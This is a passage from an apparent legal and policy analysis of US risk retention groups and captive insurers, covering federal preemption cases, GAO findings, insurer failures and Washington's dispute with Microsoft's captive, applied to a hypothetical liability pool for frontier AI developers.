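In July 2011 a federal district judge ruled for ANI and permanently barred the state from enforcing its rule against ANI's members. Nevada appealed to the Ninth Circuit in *Alliance of Nonprofits for Insurance, Risk Retention Group v. Scott J. Kipper*. Kipper was Nevada's commissioner at the time. Vermont's regulator and the insurance commissioners of California and Washington filed briefs, and California also sent a lawyer to argue.

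Three judges unanimously upheld the ruling in April 2013. They used a test from their court's decision in *National Warranty v. Greenfield* (2000), under which a law discriminates if it treats insurers differently "without an acceptable justification", such as protecting the people who benefit from insurance. According to the law firm Gordon Rees, the judges found that Nevada's only justification was ANI's lack of a certificate of authority. They did not think the certificate protected anyone, because registered groups also had to comply with the commissioner's oversight requirements and the Act gave the state other ways to protect the public.

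Nevada argued that its statutes treated every insurer without a certificate alike. The judges held that the law at issue was the commissioner's order, not the statutes behind it. This is the least convincing part of the ruling, because a commissioner enforces a general statute through orders against particular companies. If each order counts as a separate law that singles out its target, no general rule could be enforced against a risk retention group. The *Greenfield* test is a better basis for the result, since it depends on what the rule achieves for the public.

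The decision concerned who may sell the cover and left Nevada free to set the cover's terms. Under section 3905(a), a group must still meet a state's requirements for the wording and amount of compulsory car insurance. Robert Myers, a lawyer for the National Risk Retention Association, told PropertyCasualty360 (2013) that a group "can operate in any state just as if it were licensed." He overstated the result, because a federal appeals court's ruling binds only the federal courts in its region, and the Ninth Circuit covers nine western states, including California.

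### Who pays to enforce the Act

A risk retention group that defeats a state in court must usually pay its own lawyers. Section 1983, a federal statute, lets people sue state officials who violate their federal rights, and a companion statute lets the winners recover legal fees. The district judge awarded ANI fees on that basis, but the Ninth Circuit vacated the award because Congress had passed the Act to increase the supply of liability insurance, "not to confer rights on individual RRGs" (opinion quoted in Business Insurance, 2013).

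States have little reason to be careful. If a commissioner issues an unlawful order, the worst likely result for the state is that a court cancels it, perhaps three years later. Meanwhile, the group pays its lawyers and may lose customers. Five frontier AI developers could easily afford the lawsuit, but a group of small charities might settle or leave the state.

### Florida and Wisconsin

Two other courts of appeals had already read the financial responsibility clause as leaving states more power. In 1992, Florida began requiring operators of for-hire passenger vehicles to buy the first $30,000 of their liability cover from a member of the state's guaranty association. Risk retention groups cannot join the association, so they could not sell that layer. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the law in *Mears Transportation Group v. Florida* (1994), holding that Congress had expressly preserved this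 kind of law. It found no discrimination because Florida had also excluded captives, surplus lines insurers and others outside the association. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Wisconsin's law did more damage to one risk retention group, Ophthalmic Mutual Insurance Company of Vermont. In 1989 the state required doctors, for their first $400,000 of malpractice cover, either to qualify as self-insurers or to use an insurer authorised in Wisconsin. The company had insured many of the state's eye doctors, and all of them cancelled. It argued that the exception had left the Act with no effect, because no doctor would buy its policy and then pay for a second one to keep a licence.

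The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument in *Ophthalmic Mutual Insurance Company v. Josephine Musser* (1998). The judges accepted, for the purposes of the appeal, that the law had ended the group's business in Wisconsin, but reasoned that it did not forbid the group to sell there. They relied on an October 1986 speech in which Senator Slade Gorton told the Senate that financial responsibility laws usually exist to protect third parties and would remain valid even if they kept out-of-state groups from supplying the required cover. The judges acknowledged a House committee's warning that a hostile state might misuse the clause to thwart the groups, but found no evidence that Wisconsin had done so.

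### Whether the decisions conflict

*Musser* and *Kipper* can be at least partly reconciled. In *Musser*, the eye doctors' group argued discrimination before the trial judge but dropped the point on appeal, so the Seventh Circuit did not have to decide what discrimination means, which was the central issue in *Kipper*.

*Mears* and *Greenfield* are much harder to reconcile. Oregon, like Florida, required cover from a member of its guaranty association, but the Ninth Circuit struck the requirement down. Oregon's law covered car dealers' service contracts, which resemble warranties, while Florida's protected people whom a taxi might injure. That difference could have justified different results, but the Ninth Circuit later applied the same test to Nevada's car insurance, which also protects injured strangers. The courts disagree about what counts as discrimination. The Eleventh Circuit found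 none because Florida had excluded other kinds of insurer too, whereas the Ninth Circuit requires a good reason for the exclusion, however many other insurers it affects.

Neither reading fits the text well. The Ninth Circuit's reading lets a state refuse a particular group that is financially unsound but not groups in general, which gives the words "may include or exclude" a narrow meaning. Under the Eleventh Circuit's, a legislature can avoid the ban on discrimination by excluding surplus lines insurers and captives in the same sentence. The states have the stronger argument, since Congress named risk retention groups among the sources of cover that a state may exclude, and Gorton's speech describes the result that the Ninth Circuit forbade. But his speech is one senator's view, and *Kipper* is the law in the western states.

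### Suing the group directly

A state may also want to make sure insurance money reaches the injured person. New York requires each liability policy issued there to let an injured person sue the insurer if a judgment against the insured goes unpaid for 30 days. Without such a law, the injured person generally has no claim against the insurer, because its contract is with the insured.

Renata Wadsworth tried to use the New York law against Allied Professionals Insurance Company, an Arizona risk retention group with more than 4,000 policyholders in New York, including acupuncturists, chiropractors and massage therapists. Her chiropractor had pleaded guilty to assault for touching her sexually without her consent. She won a $101,175 civil judgment against him, but he did not pay it, so she sued the group.

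The plaintiff lost in the Second Circuit in *Wadsworth v. Allied Professionals Ins.* (2014). Her lawyer argued that Congress had wanted only to stop states from discriminating, and that New York's rule allowing direct lawsuits against insurers applied to everyone. Judge Gerard Lynch answered that Congress had banned discrimination in a separate paragraph, so its ban on regulating a group "directly or indirectly" had to cover more than that. Congress had also excused groups from some rules that states impose on the insurers they license, such as membership of a guaranty fund, which would make little sense if equal treatment were the only aim. The Act does not list allowing direct lawsuits among the powers it leaves to other states.

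After the decision, the group still owed the chiropractor whatever his policy promised, but Wadsworth could not use the New York law to make it pay her. The same problem could be far more serious after an AI catastrophe. Suppose people in New York win $1 billion from a developer bankrupted by the accident. New York also requires policies to provide that the insured's bankruptcy does not release the insurer, but the court's reasoning would probably exempt an out-of-state group from that rule too. If the group had promised only to reimburse damages the developer had already paid, it might argue that it owed nothing, because the developer could not pay first. Whether that argument worked would depend largely on Vermont's law and the policy's wording, neither of which New York would have approved.

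### The GAO's report of 2011

Most disputes between states and risk retention groups never reach an appeals court. The GAO examined such disputes in *Risk Retention Groups* (2011). It sent an online questionnaire to the insurance regulators of the fifty states and the District of Columbia, and 49 of the 51 replied. It also interviewed 13 regulators and representatives of 11 groups. Because it did not choose them at random, their accounts illustrate what can happen but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

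Risk retention groups wrote about $2.5 billion of premiums in 2010, roughly 3 percent of American commercial liability insurance, and 95 percent of those premiums came from outside the groups' domiciles. The GAO found three main sources of dispute.

The Act does not set out a procedure for registration. Some states treat the plan and accounts that a group sends them as a notice, while others treat them as an application that they may refuse. One group wrote to a state in May 2006 and received its approval in April 2008. Another filed in about 40 states, of which a third accepted the filing, a third asked further questions and the rest did not answer. In a 2009 survey of 260 groups by the trade journal Risk Retention Reporter, 44 percent said that states had made them wait for review and approval, though the groups had an interest in complaining. Regulators had complaints too. In the GAO's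 *Survey of State Regulators on Risk Retention Group*, 13 of the 49 regulators said that some groups had sold insurance in their state in 2010 without registering.

Groups have also disputed the fees that states charge them. The Act lets states tax a group's premiums but does not mention fees, and federal district courts have struck down some, including one that charged a percentage of a group's business to pay for regulation. One group with $124 million of premiums said it paid more than $500,000 a year in fees outside its domicile, or about 0.4 percent of premiums. Another, with premiums of about $1 million, paid $6,000 to $7,000, or about 0.6 to 0.7 percent. These are modest sums, and for each of the four most common fees, states on average charged out-of-state groups less than they charged ordinary insurers or the groups they had chartered themselves. The stronger complaint is that the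 fees may be unlawful but cost less to pay than to challenge in court.

States and groups also disagreed about what counts as liability insurance. Five regulators told the GAO that groups could not insure obligations such as vehicle service contracts and builders' warranties, or sell stop-loss cover, which protects an employer's health plan against unusually large claims. California ordered one group to stop selling stop-loss cover to car dealers. A federal judge temporarily blocked the order, but the group stopped selling the policies in California before the court resolved the dispute.

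This last disagreement could affect AI developers that promise to reimburse their customers for lawsuits. Because such a promise is a contract, a hostile regulator might argue that insuring it is outside the Act. The developers would have a good answer, because the underlying claims come from injured outsiders, as the Act's definition requires. Their case would be weaker if the group insured a guarantee that the model would work.

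The regulators' answers to the GAO's opinion questions were as follows.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Have groups made liability cover more available to buyers who struggle to find it? | 17 | 8 | 24 |
| Have groups made it more affordable for them? | 13 | 9 | 26 |
| Should the Act let groups sell property insurance? | 5 | 32 | 12 |
| Should the federal government have the main role in settling disputes between states and groups? | 6 | 29 | 14 |

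Twenty-two regulators called the Act's safeguards inadequate or very inadequate, 8 called them adequate and none called them very adequate. Some dissatisfaction was likely, because the Act takes power away from these regulators. Yet 48 of the 49 reported that they had not asked another state to examine a group in the previous two years, which a regulator seriously worried about a particular group could have done. However, the regulators complained mainly about low capital and the lack of a guaranty fund, and an examination would not have fixed either.

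The GAO asked Congress to consider clarifying the Act's provisions on registration, fees and permitted types of cover. Its examples did not include the financial responsibility clause, although the report described the split between the courts. A bill introduced in June 2011, H.R. 2126, would have let the Federal Insurance Office, a part of the Treasury, rule on whether the Act preempted a state's action. It would also have let groups insure commercial property. Neither change became law. Congress had still not amended the Act in January 2022, when the GAO closed its request as not implemented. The NAIC published an updated handbook in 2020 that covers court decisions and fees, but it is only guidance, and states can ignore it.

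### A state insurance mandate for AI developers

No state appears to require frontier AI developers to carry liability insurance. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to carry insurance. The closest existing rule is California's requirement that companies testing self-driving cars on public roads show they can pay $5 million in damages.

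Suppose a state goes further and requires each frontier developer to hold a permit, which it grants only to developers that carry $1 billion of liability cover from an admitted insurer. The five developers from the earlier examples offer policies from their Vermont risk retention group instead, and the state rejects those policies.

The state would argue that Congress explicitly gave it this choice. The insurance is meant to protect people who had no say in choosing the insurer, which was the concern in Gorton's speech. The law would not single out risk retention groups, because it would also exclude surplus lines insurers and offshore captives. The state would also have a reason to prefer admitted insurers, because regulators can review their policy wording and a guaranty fund backs them.

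The developers would answer that the guaranty fund is a poor reason for the mandate, because Congress barred risk retention groups from the funds, and a fund that usually pays at most $300,000 per claim adds little to a $1 billion policy. They could also argue that the mandate amounts to a ban, because admitted insurers do not sell $1 billion of AI cover. The 1986 Senate debate included a warning against laws that "unjustifiably prohibit" a group's operation. The state could reply that it need not accept unsound insurance even when sound insurance is scarce, and that a developer could set aside its own money instead if the law allowed self-insurance, as Wisconsin's did.

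In California, Anthropic's home state, the developers would probably win if the state's only objection was that the group lacked a California licence. In Wisconsin or Florida, the state would probably win. The outcome in New York is less certain, because *Wadsworth* read the Act's preemption very broadly, but the judges also listed the financial responsibility clause among the powers that other states keep.

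If the state required insurance without requiring a permit, the clause would not apply and the state would lose its best argument. A law that only required developers to buy from admitted insurers would have to survive the Act's general ban on indirect regulation, and *Musser* and *Mears* would help little.

A legislature could avoid much of the dispute by setting conditions that any insurer could meet, with or without a state licence. It could accept any policy backed by cash or collateralized reinsurance equal to the largest payment promised for one accident, and require the policy to let injured people sue the insurer directly. A group with $1 billion in trust would meet the first condition, but one with $60 million of assets would not. Under *Greenfield*, a state may refuse an unsound group, and both conditions protect the people the insurance is for, so the rule would have a fair chance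 of surviving a challenge even in the Ninth Circuit.

The second condition differs from the New York rule that the court rejected in *Wadsworth*, though the developers might argue that the two are the same. New York imposed its rule on every liability policy issued in the state. Under the permit law, the group could sell any policies it liked, and the state would decide only which of them qualified a developer for a permit.

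## Risk retention groups that failed, and who bore the losses

National Warranty, the risk retention group that defeated Oregon's guaranty association requirement in *Greenfield*, failed in 2003 with no guaranty fund behind it.

Twenty-two risk retention groups failed between 1987 and 2003, according to the GAO's first *Risk Retention Groups* report (2005). Regulators liquidated 21 of them, and in 14 of those liquidations some policyholders' claims were not paid in full or probably would not be. When a claim goes unpaid, the policyholder still owes the damages, and the injured person bears whatever the policyholder can't pay.

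### Repair contracts insured from the Cayman Islands

In a vehicle service contract, the seller promises to pay for a car's repairs after the manufacturer's warranty ends. National Warranty's policyholders were the companies that sold these contracts, not the car owners, although many buyers think they have bought insurance.

National Warranty ran its business from Lincoln, Nebraska, but was domiciled in the Cayman Islands. Magistrate Judge Stewart, who handled its lawsuit in 1998, wrote that it obtained its Cayman charter in 1984, in time for the Act's exception for offshore groups licensed before 1985.

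Other states seem to have noticed the trouble only when payments stopped. In June 2003, *Automotive News Says Service Contract Insurer in Liquidation* (F&I and Showroom, 2003) reported that Nebraska's insurance department had received complaints from two local consumers, several dealers in different states and four other state regulators. By then National Warranty had gone to court in the Cayman Islands. *Warranty Insurance Company Granted Protection* (F&I and Showroom, 2003) reported that the court granted provisional liquidation, a form of bankruptcy protection, and that the company said the order "restrains indefinitely any legal action" against it. Warranty Week (2003) wrote that people began to understand how unusual their situation was only then.

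National Warranty had insured at least 600,000 contracts. Its liquidators estimated the losses at $58 million to $74 million, or roughly $100 to $125 per contract, while competitors guessed $100 million or more. Some owners could lose more than the average, because a person whose gearbox failed might have to pay for the whole repair. Two years later, the GAO described the contracts as largely worthless.

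The estate apparently blamed its professional advisers, and in May 2005 it sued several Deloitte firms and the actuarial firm Milliman, according to OffshoreAlert's *National Warranty Insurance Risk Retention Group v. Deloitte & Touche et al* (2005). The company was still in liquidation in November 2009, when the Cayman court transferred the case to another division. The company had its headquarters in Nebraska, but the liquidators had declined to give the GAO any information beyond what they published on their website.

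### Three groups with one manager

The losses were larger in Tennessee, which had licensed three groups for lawyers, doctors and hospitals, with about 50,000 members in total. Reciprocal of America, a Virginia insurer, had founded all three, and its manager, The Reciprocal Group, managed them as well.

After the groups failed, Tennessee's insurance commissioner became their receiver, the official who takes control of a failed insurer. She alleged in court that the manager had made it impossible for the groups to replace it. The groups had borrowed from the manager, from Reciprocal of America and from their affiliates, and they could not replace the manager until they repaid the loans. They also had to pass 90 to 100 percent of their risk, and the same share of their premiums, to Reciprocal of America as reinsurer. According to the commissioner, the premiums they kept were too small to repay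 the loans.

These allegations were still in litigation when the GAO reported. The collapse can be explained without them, because the groups had reinsured nearly all their business with one company, Reciprocal of America. A Virginia court put it into receivership on January 29, 2003, and a Tennessee court did the same to the three groups two days later.

Many of the groups' members lived in Virginia, whose insurance department received 150 to 200 calls from them. The callers were shocked to learn that they belonged to a risk retention group and had no guaranty fund protection. The Act's printed warning had not helped much, and a Virginia regulator said that "Who reads their insurance policies?" was a common response.

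In 2004 Tennessee estimated that members' losses could exceed $200 million, an average of $4,000 each, but the burden would be very uneven. A surgeon with no claims would lose only some prepaid premium. One who owed a malpractice judgment might have to pay it personally, and an injured patient would collect nothing from a surgeon who couldn't pay.

A pool of AI developers could depend on reinsurers just as heavily. If it kept $50 million of each $1 billion policy and reinsured the rest, 95 percent of the promised money would come from companies that injured people normally could not sue. The pool could reduce the risk that reinsurers would not pay by using many unrelated reinsurers and demanding collateral, but both would be hard if few reinsurers wanted the business.

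### Two truckers' insurers

Nevada licensed Spirit Commercial Auto Risk Retention Group, which began insuring trucking companies in 2012 with limits of up to $1 million. Its president praised the group's "strong growth curve" in a press release carried by InsuranceNewsNet, *Spirit Commercial Auto Risk Retention Group Inc Reinsurance Placement Extended to 2019*.

On February 27, 2019, a Nevada court found Spirit Commercial Auto Risk Retention Group insolvent and unable to pay all its claims, and made the state's insurance commissioner its permanent receiver. A month later, Captive.com's *3 Lessons from the Spirit Commercial Auto RRG Failure* (2019) said it was too early to know why the group had failed. The group went into liquidation on November 6, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2019).

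The Missouri Department of Insurance's *Spirit Commercial Auto Risk Retention Group Inc* lists the group's registration in March 2012 and its withdrawal on March 14, 2019, fifteen days after the Nevada order, but no consumer complaints or regulatory action on its conduct. Missouri may still have known of problems before the order, because regulators often share concerns privately.

People with claims against Spirit's customers had to wait for payment through the insurer's liquidation. The receiver told a federal court in Kentucky that it had no authority to settle a $750,000 judgment outside that process, according to Lexis Legal News' *Receiver*.

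The liquidator's reports on Global Hawk, a Vermont group that also insured truckers, are much fuller. Global Hawk had moved its domicile from South Carolina in 2009, and at the end of 2019 it reported assets of $42.7 million, including $37.6 million of cash and investments, and liabilities of $34.9 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Vermont-Domiciled Global Hawk Insurance Placed Into Liquidation* (2020). It had policies in force in seven states, not including Vermont.

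Vermont's insurance commissioner obtained a court order to seize the company in May 2020 and another to liquidate it in June. J. David Leslie, the special deputy who ran the liquidation for the commissioner, reported in *Liquidator's Third Status Report* only $185,126 in cash and investments by the end of 2021, plus $3.6 million of premium refunded by reinsurers.

The liquidator sued the former president, an insurance agency he controlled and an investment adviser, alleging fraud and conversion, the wrongful taking of someone else's property. The president invoked his right against self-incrimination and did not produce records as ordered. In June 2022, at the liquidator's request, a federal court entered a default against him as a penalty for his conduct in the lawsuit, without a trial on the allegations. The investment adviser settled.

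The agency had also issued what Leslie (2023), in *Liquidator's Fifth Status Report*, called "ghost policies". It presumably collected premiums for them but never entered them in Global Hawk's books. About 17 percent of the 646 claim forms related to these policies. The truckers who bought them, and anyone they later injured, thought the truckers were insured.

Global Hawk's accounts had estimated its policy liabilities at $23.75 million, which the liquidator thought substantially too low. In May 2023 the estate had $3.36 million, enough to pay about 14 cents on the dollar even by that estimate, before liquidation costs. The liquidator's best hope of paying more was a lawsuit accusing Global Hawk's auditor, Crowe, of missing irregularities. Three years after the seizure, he had ruled on 39 of 661 claims and reported no distribution to claimants. In August 2024 the Vermont Superior Court approved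 a third batch of claims (*Order Approving Liquidator's Third Report of Claims*, 2024), which established only what the estate owed on them.

The seven states where Global Hawk sold policies probably could have done little earlier. They could have asked a court to stop a group in hazardous financial condition, but their information about Global Hawk came mainly from the company itself, which had filed accounts showing a surplus of $7.8 million.

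### Managers and uneven standards

In December 2003 the Congressional Research Service (2003) suggested that the recent failures, particularly National Warranty's, might lead Congress to re-examine the Act. The chairman of the House Financial Services Committee asked the GAO to investigate. In July 2004 the GAO surveyed the insurance regulators of every state and the District of Columbia, and all but Maryland's replied. It also interviewed regulators in 14 states, compared the laws of the six states that had chartered the most groups, and examined 16 of the 22 failures using court files, regulators' records and interviews.

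Of the 36 regulators with an opinion, 33 said that risk retention groups had made insurance more available and affordable to buyers who struggled to find it. But only 8 of 42 considered the Act's safeguards adequate, while 28 called them inadequate or very inadequate. Four of those 8 were from Vermont, Hawaii, Nevada and the District of Columbia, which are leading domiciles for the groups.

The critics rarely used their powers. Nearly half of the regulators had contacted a group's domicile with concerns in the previous two years, but only five had ever asked a domicile to examine a group. Pennsylvania, where groups collected more premiums than in any other state, did not analyse their financial reports. Texas regulators said they lacked the staff to convert each group's accounts into the format their analysts used.

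The GAO also found that states generally required several million dollars of starting capital from ordinary insurers but often no more than $500,000 from a group licensed as a captive. Only 7 of 19 regulators said that such groups had to meet NAIC's risk-based capital rules. These differences in standards dated from NAIC's accreditation review of Vermont, which began in 1993 and lasted about two years. NAIC decided that its required solvency laws did not suit risk retention groups but wrote nothing to replace them, and other captive domiciles later benefited from the same exemption.

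In 10 of the 16 failures, the GAO found signs that the people managing the group had put their own interests first. At Charter, a Nebraska group that failed in 1992, managers set premiums too low in order to sell more policies. A director and a manager controlled the firm that decided whether to pay claims. Together with the group, they also controlled its reinsurer. At Nonprofits' Mutual, a Vermont group that failed in 2000, the management company charged excessive fees under a contract that renewed for five years unless the group cancelled it a year before it expired. Members said they did not know about this term.

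Congress had expected a group's members to supervise it closely because they would bear its losses. That is plausible for a few hospitals that each invest millions, but much less so for 50,000 professionals who want a cheap policy. Some states did not require that members contribute capital or be allowed to vote for directors. The GAO compared the groups to mutual funds, which also hire outside firms to run them. Congress had protected fund investors in 1940 by requiring independent directors and letting the board end the manager's contract.

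The GAO recommended that states, acting through NAIC, adopt common standards on accounting, capital and disclosure of affiliated companies. It also suggested that Congress:

- limit the Act's preemption to groups from states that had adopted those standards;
- require every member to contribute capital and have a vote;
- require a majority of directors to be independent of the manager;
- put a clearer warning about guaranty funds on applications and marketing as well as policies.

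It opposed admitting the groups to guaranty funds, on the grounds that this would weaken members' incentive to supervise them and make competing insurers pay for their failures.

NAIC acted on much of this through its accreditation programme and was also working on governance rules, according to the GAO's 2011 report. Congress did not make the preemption conditional.

Vermont's test of a director's independence probably concentrates on ties to contractors because of failures in which managers exploited inattentive members. Five AI developers would be attentive members with expert staff, so a predatory manager would be a smaller danger. They would be more likely to agree to hold too little capital, which Vermont's test would not prevent.

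### The cost of answering to every state

The best evidence for one-state supervision concerns its cost. *The Cost of Duplicative Regulation* (Leverty, 2012) compared risk retention groups with ordinary insurers that specialise in commercial liability, because the groups sell similar insurance in many states but are regulated mainly by one. According to Insurance Journal's *Expense Report* (2012), Leverty estimated that regulation by many states adds 26 percent on average to an insurer's expense ratio, the share of premiums spent on running costs. If a group spent 20 cents of each premium dollar on expenses, an otherwise identical insurer regulated by many states would spend about 25 cents.

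Leverty also found that the average ordinary insurer spent about $9 million a year complying with regulations and the average risk retention group $2.9 million, according to Insurance Journal's *The Cost of Duplicate Regulation* (2012). These totals are less informative than the 26 percent figure because ordinary insurers are usually much bigger. In 2003, about 60 percent of established groups collected less than $10 million in premiums, compared with 27 percent of ordinary insurers.

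Part of the difference could also come from the kinds of companies that form groups. A hospital association that already knows its members may spend less on finding customers, whoever regulates it. The study also measured what extra regulation costs but not what it prevents. A second regulator who checks the same accounts is valuable only if the first missed something.

Avoiding the cost of entering other states would save a catastrophe pool little compared with the cost of its capital. Leverty put the cost of entering each new state at $74,500, so entering 49 others would cost about $3.7 million. If the pool's owners could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere, tying up $1 billion in the pool would cost them $100 million a year. The developers would gain more from avoiding other states' power over their prices, policy wording and capital than from avoiding the paperwork.

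### Did groups look for weak regulators?

Some risk retention groups seem to have chosen states with looser rules. The clearest evidence in the GAO's 2005 report concerns groups that insured sellers of vehicle service contracts. Until 2001, almost all of these groups were in Hawaii. That year Hawaii began to require annual proof that the sellers could meet their customers' claims, and afterwards every new group went to South Carolina or the District of Columbia. Vermont refused to license them at all. Hawaii's regulator attributed the change to the tougher rule, which is a reasonable explanation given the timing.

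Three groups also moved their domicile while their original regulators had unresolved orders against them. One left Hawaii after the state ordered it to stop selling unauthorised products to the public, and South Carolina let its owners form a new group with almost the same name. An ordinary insurer that moved would still have needed a licence from its old state to sell there, so the old regulator could have kept enforcing its order, but a risk retention group needs no such licence.

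But three groups are a small fraction of the 182 operating in 2004, and movement alone does not show that weaker rules caused more failures. Insurance Journal reported that South Carolina's regulator put Capital Assurance, a group of warranty companies, into receivership in 2007 because its main owner was in financial trouble. The risk of depending on a single member would have existed in any domicile.

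Even weaker evidence is that 73 of the 115 groups active in 2003 sold nothing in their home state, which could mean they sought either lax supervision or officials who understand captives. Global Hawk had moved from South Carolina to Vermont, which had a higher minimum capital requirement, and then failed there with nearly all its reported money missing. Vermont had told the GAO that it would not license groups formed mainly to profit their founders. By the time Global Hawk failed, its founding member could cast more than half the votes.

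NAIC calculated for the GAO that 1.83 percent of risk retention groups failed in an average year between 1987 and 2003, compared with 0.78 percent of property and casualty insurers. The difference was statistically significant, but the insurers included very large companies selling household insurance, and NAIC did not adjust for size or age. Small, young insurers that sell only liability cover might fail more often under any regulator.

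The record later improved. Of the 182 or more groups in operation, eight became insolvent between 2004 and 2010, a rate of at most about 0.6 percent a year. The true improvement was probably smaller, because the earlier figure counted every group that a regulator took over, including any that were still solvent. Liability claims also take years to arrive, so some weak groups formed after 2002 may not have had time to fail.

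No published study appears to compare failure rates by domicile, and doing so well would be difficult. Suppose a strict state has 60 groups, of which 1 percent fail each year, and a lax state has 40, of which 2 percent fail. Over ten years, the expected totals are six failures in the strict state and eight in the lax one. Chance could easily move either total by two or three, so a decade of data might not reveal that groups in the lax state fail at twice the rate. Catastrophe pools would be even harder to compare, because a badly capitalised pool would look healthy until a disaster happened.

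The formal warning can come late, as it did in Vermont's newest case. Graph Insurance Group stopped selling policies in December 2022, and its estimated obligations rose substantially in 2023. By the end of 2024 its liabilities exceeded its assets, and the risk-based capital rules placed it in the "mandatory control" category, S&P Global reported. In 2025 Vermont sought an order to rehabilitate it.

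### Forty cents on the dollar

Suppose a failed insurer has $40 million and owes $100 million, and the policyholders who caused the harm have no money. If the insurer is a risk retention group, the liquidator pays every claimant 40 cents on the dollar. If it is an admitted insurer, a guaranty fund pays each claim up to a limit, usually $300,000. The fund then takes over that part of the claim against the failed insurer, and the claimant keeps the claim for the rest.

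| Claims | From the risk retention group | From the admitted insurer and guaranty fund | Gain from the fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 claims of $100,000 | $40,000 each | $100,000 each | $60 million |
| One claim of $100 million | $40 million | $40.18 million | $180,000 |

With a thousand small claims, the fund pays $100 million, recovers $40 million from the liquidator and bears a net cost of $60 million, and every claimant receives full payment. With one large claim, the fund pays $300,000, and the claimant then collects 40 percent of the remaining $99.7 million, or $39.88 million.

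In general, if the insurer can pay a fraction *r* of what it owes, a fund with limit *G* adds

(1 − *r*) × min(*c*, *G*)

to a claim of size *c*. Once a claim exceeds the limit, its size no longer matters, so the fund's total contribution to large claims depends on the number of claimants and how much the insurer can pay.

Guaranty funds do help people with small claims. When the Oklahoma car insurer Top Flight failed in 2005 without money to pay claims, the state's insurance commissioner said the guaranty fund would back its policies, according to Claims Journal (2005). When the Delaware captive ACRE went into liquidation in January 2025, the Delaware Department of Insurance told claimants they had no such protection because ACRE was a captive. A fund can also pay claims while a liquidator is still collecting assets, which would have helped Global Hawk's claimants.

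An AI catastrophe could resemble either row of the table. Suppose a cyberattack costs a million people $1,000 each, and the responsible developer's pool can pay $400 million. A guaranty fund would owe the remaining $600 million and could, in principle, compensate every victim in full. One state's fund might raise $200 million a year, so this would take three years, or less if the victims lived in many states. In a disaster like this, victims would lose a lot by not having a fund.

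A guaranty fund would help far less with mass deaths. If a thousand families each had a $10 million claim and the pool held $1 billion, each family would receive $1 million. A guaranty fund would raise that to $1.27 million, at a net cost of $270 million, which is only 3 percent of the $9 billion shortfall. The pool could pay the families the same amount by holding $1.27 billion instead.

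## Microsoft's captive and the State of Washington

Unlike a risk retention group, a pure captive has no federal Act to rely on when another state objects to it. It is licensed by its domicile and has no right to operate anywhere else, which seldom causes trouble because it insures only its owner and the owner's affiliates. In 2018 Washington's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, challenged Microsoft's captive.

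### The order against Cypress

Microsoft set up Cypress Insurance Company in Arizona in 2008 to insure itself and the companies it controlled. On May 9, 2018, according to Captive International's *Washington state issues cease & desist order to Microsoft captive* (2018), the office of Washington Insurance Commissioner Mike Kreidler ordered Cypress to stop selling policies directly to Microsoft without a fronting insurer.

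The Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Order to Cease and Desist* lists Cypress's connections to Washington: Microsoft had its principal place of business in Redmond, Cypress insured some liabilities in the state, and four of its five directors appeared to be Microsoft employees. Cypress had no Washington licence, and no broker licensed there had placed its policies. It had collected about $71.2 million in premiums from Microsoft since 2013 without paying the state's 2 percent premium tax, which came to about $1.42 million. The office did not question Cypress's ability to pay claims in the order.

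Microsoft and Washington settled in August for $876,820, of which $573,905 was tax and $302,915 was interest and penalties, according to Captive.com's *Microsoft Settles, Washington Asks Captives To "Pay Their Fair Share"* (2018). By then the state put Cypress's premiums since 2008 at more than $91 million. A 2 percent tax on that amount would be about $1.8 million, but the tax in the settlement corresponds to only about $29 million of premiums. Washington may have agreed to tax only the risks located there, or may have accepted a discount. Microsoft kept its captive and began placing new policies through a surplus lines broker, who would pay the tax.

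Kreidler called captives "a gray area in state law". Bruce Wright, a lawyer at Eversheds Sutherland, thought the problem was specific to Washington. He said in *Microsoft's Captive Tax Issues Not Applicable in Most Other States* (2018) that 46 states have a direct placement statute. Such a statute lets a company buy insurance directly from an insurer the state has not licensed, usually in return for a tax. Washington had none, so Microsoft could not have made its purchases lawful just by paying a tax.

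### Where an insurance contract is made

Microsoft could have argued that Washington had no power over a contract made in Arizona. The best authority for that argument is *State Board of Insurance v. Todd Shipyards* (1962), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Texas tax.

Texas charged companies 5 percent of the premiums they paid to unlicensed insurers for cover on Texas risks. Todd Shipyards, a New York company, owned property in Texas but insured it with London insurers in New York, where it paid the premiums and would collect on any claims. The insurers had no office or agent in Texas and did not investigate claims there, so the insurance's only link to the state was the location of the property.

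Justice William Douglas, writing for the majority, relied on the history of the McCarran-Ferguson Act, the 1945 law that left insurance regulation to the states. Three earlier decisions, the first from 1897, had stopped states from taxing or punishing the purchase of insurance outside their borders. In its report on the Act, the House committee named all three and said that Congress did not intend to give the states more power than those decisions allowed. Douglas declined to reconsider them because Congress had relied on them when it passed the Act.

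Justice Hugo Black dissented. He wrote that licensed insurers paid for Texas's system of regulation and that the tax stopped unlicensed insurers from undercutting them. Without the tax, companies had a reason to insure Texas property with insurers that Texas could not supervise. The same objection applies to captives today, although a captive's owner often wants cover that licensed insurers refuse to sell.

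Cypress's position under *Todd Shipyards* was uncertain, and the settlement did not resolve it. The committee's report described the protected contracts as including those that a state's own residents make elsewhere, which would help a Washington company that bought its policy in Arizona. But Douglas also stressed that Todd was not based in Texas, whereas Microsoft was based in Washington. And if Cypress's directors had agreed to the policies in Redmond, the contracts were not made wholly in Arizona.

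A captive that wants this protection has to hold its meetings, issue policies, receive premiums and pay claims in its domicile. These steps are much weaker evidence of location for a captive than for a shipyard buying from unrelated insurers in London, because the buyer owns the captive and can hold the meetings wherever its lawyers advise.

### Starbucks, Alaska Airlines and the law of 2021

After the settlement Kreidler invited other captives to report themselves, with lower fines for those that did so early, and sixteen came forward. Costco's captive settled for $3.6 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Washington Tells Captives for Starbucks, Alaska Air to Stop Insuring Risk* (2019). In December 2019 Kreidler ordered Starbucks' captive, Olympic Casualty, to pay $22.8 million in taxes, interest and penalties, plus a $1.1 million fine. Olympic demanded a hearing. It had collected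 $633.4 million in premiums since 2008, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Starbucks, Alaska Air captive insurers ordered to stop insuring risk in Washington*.

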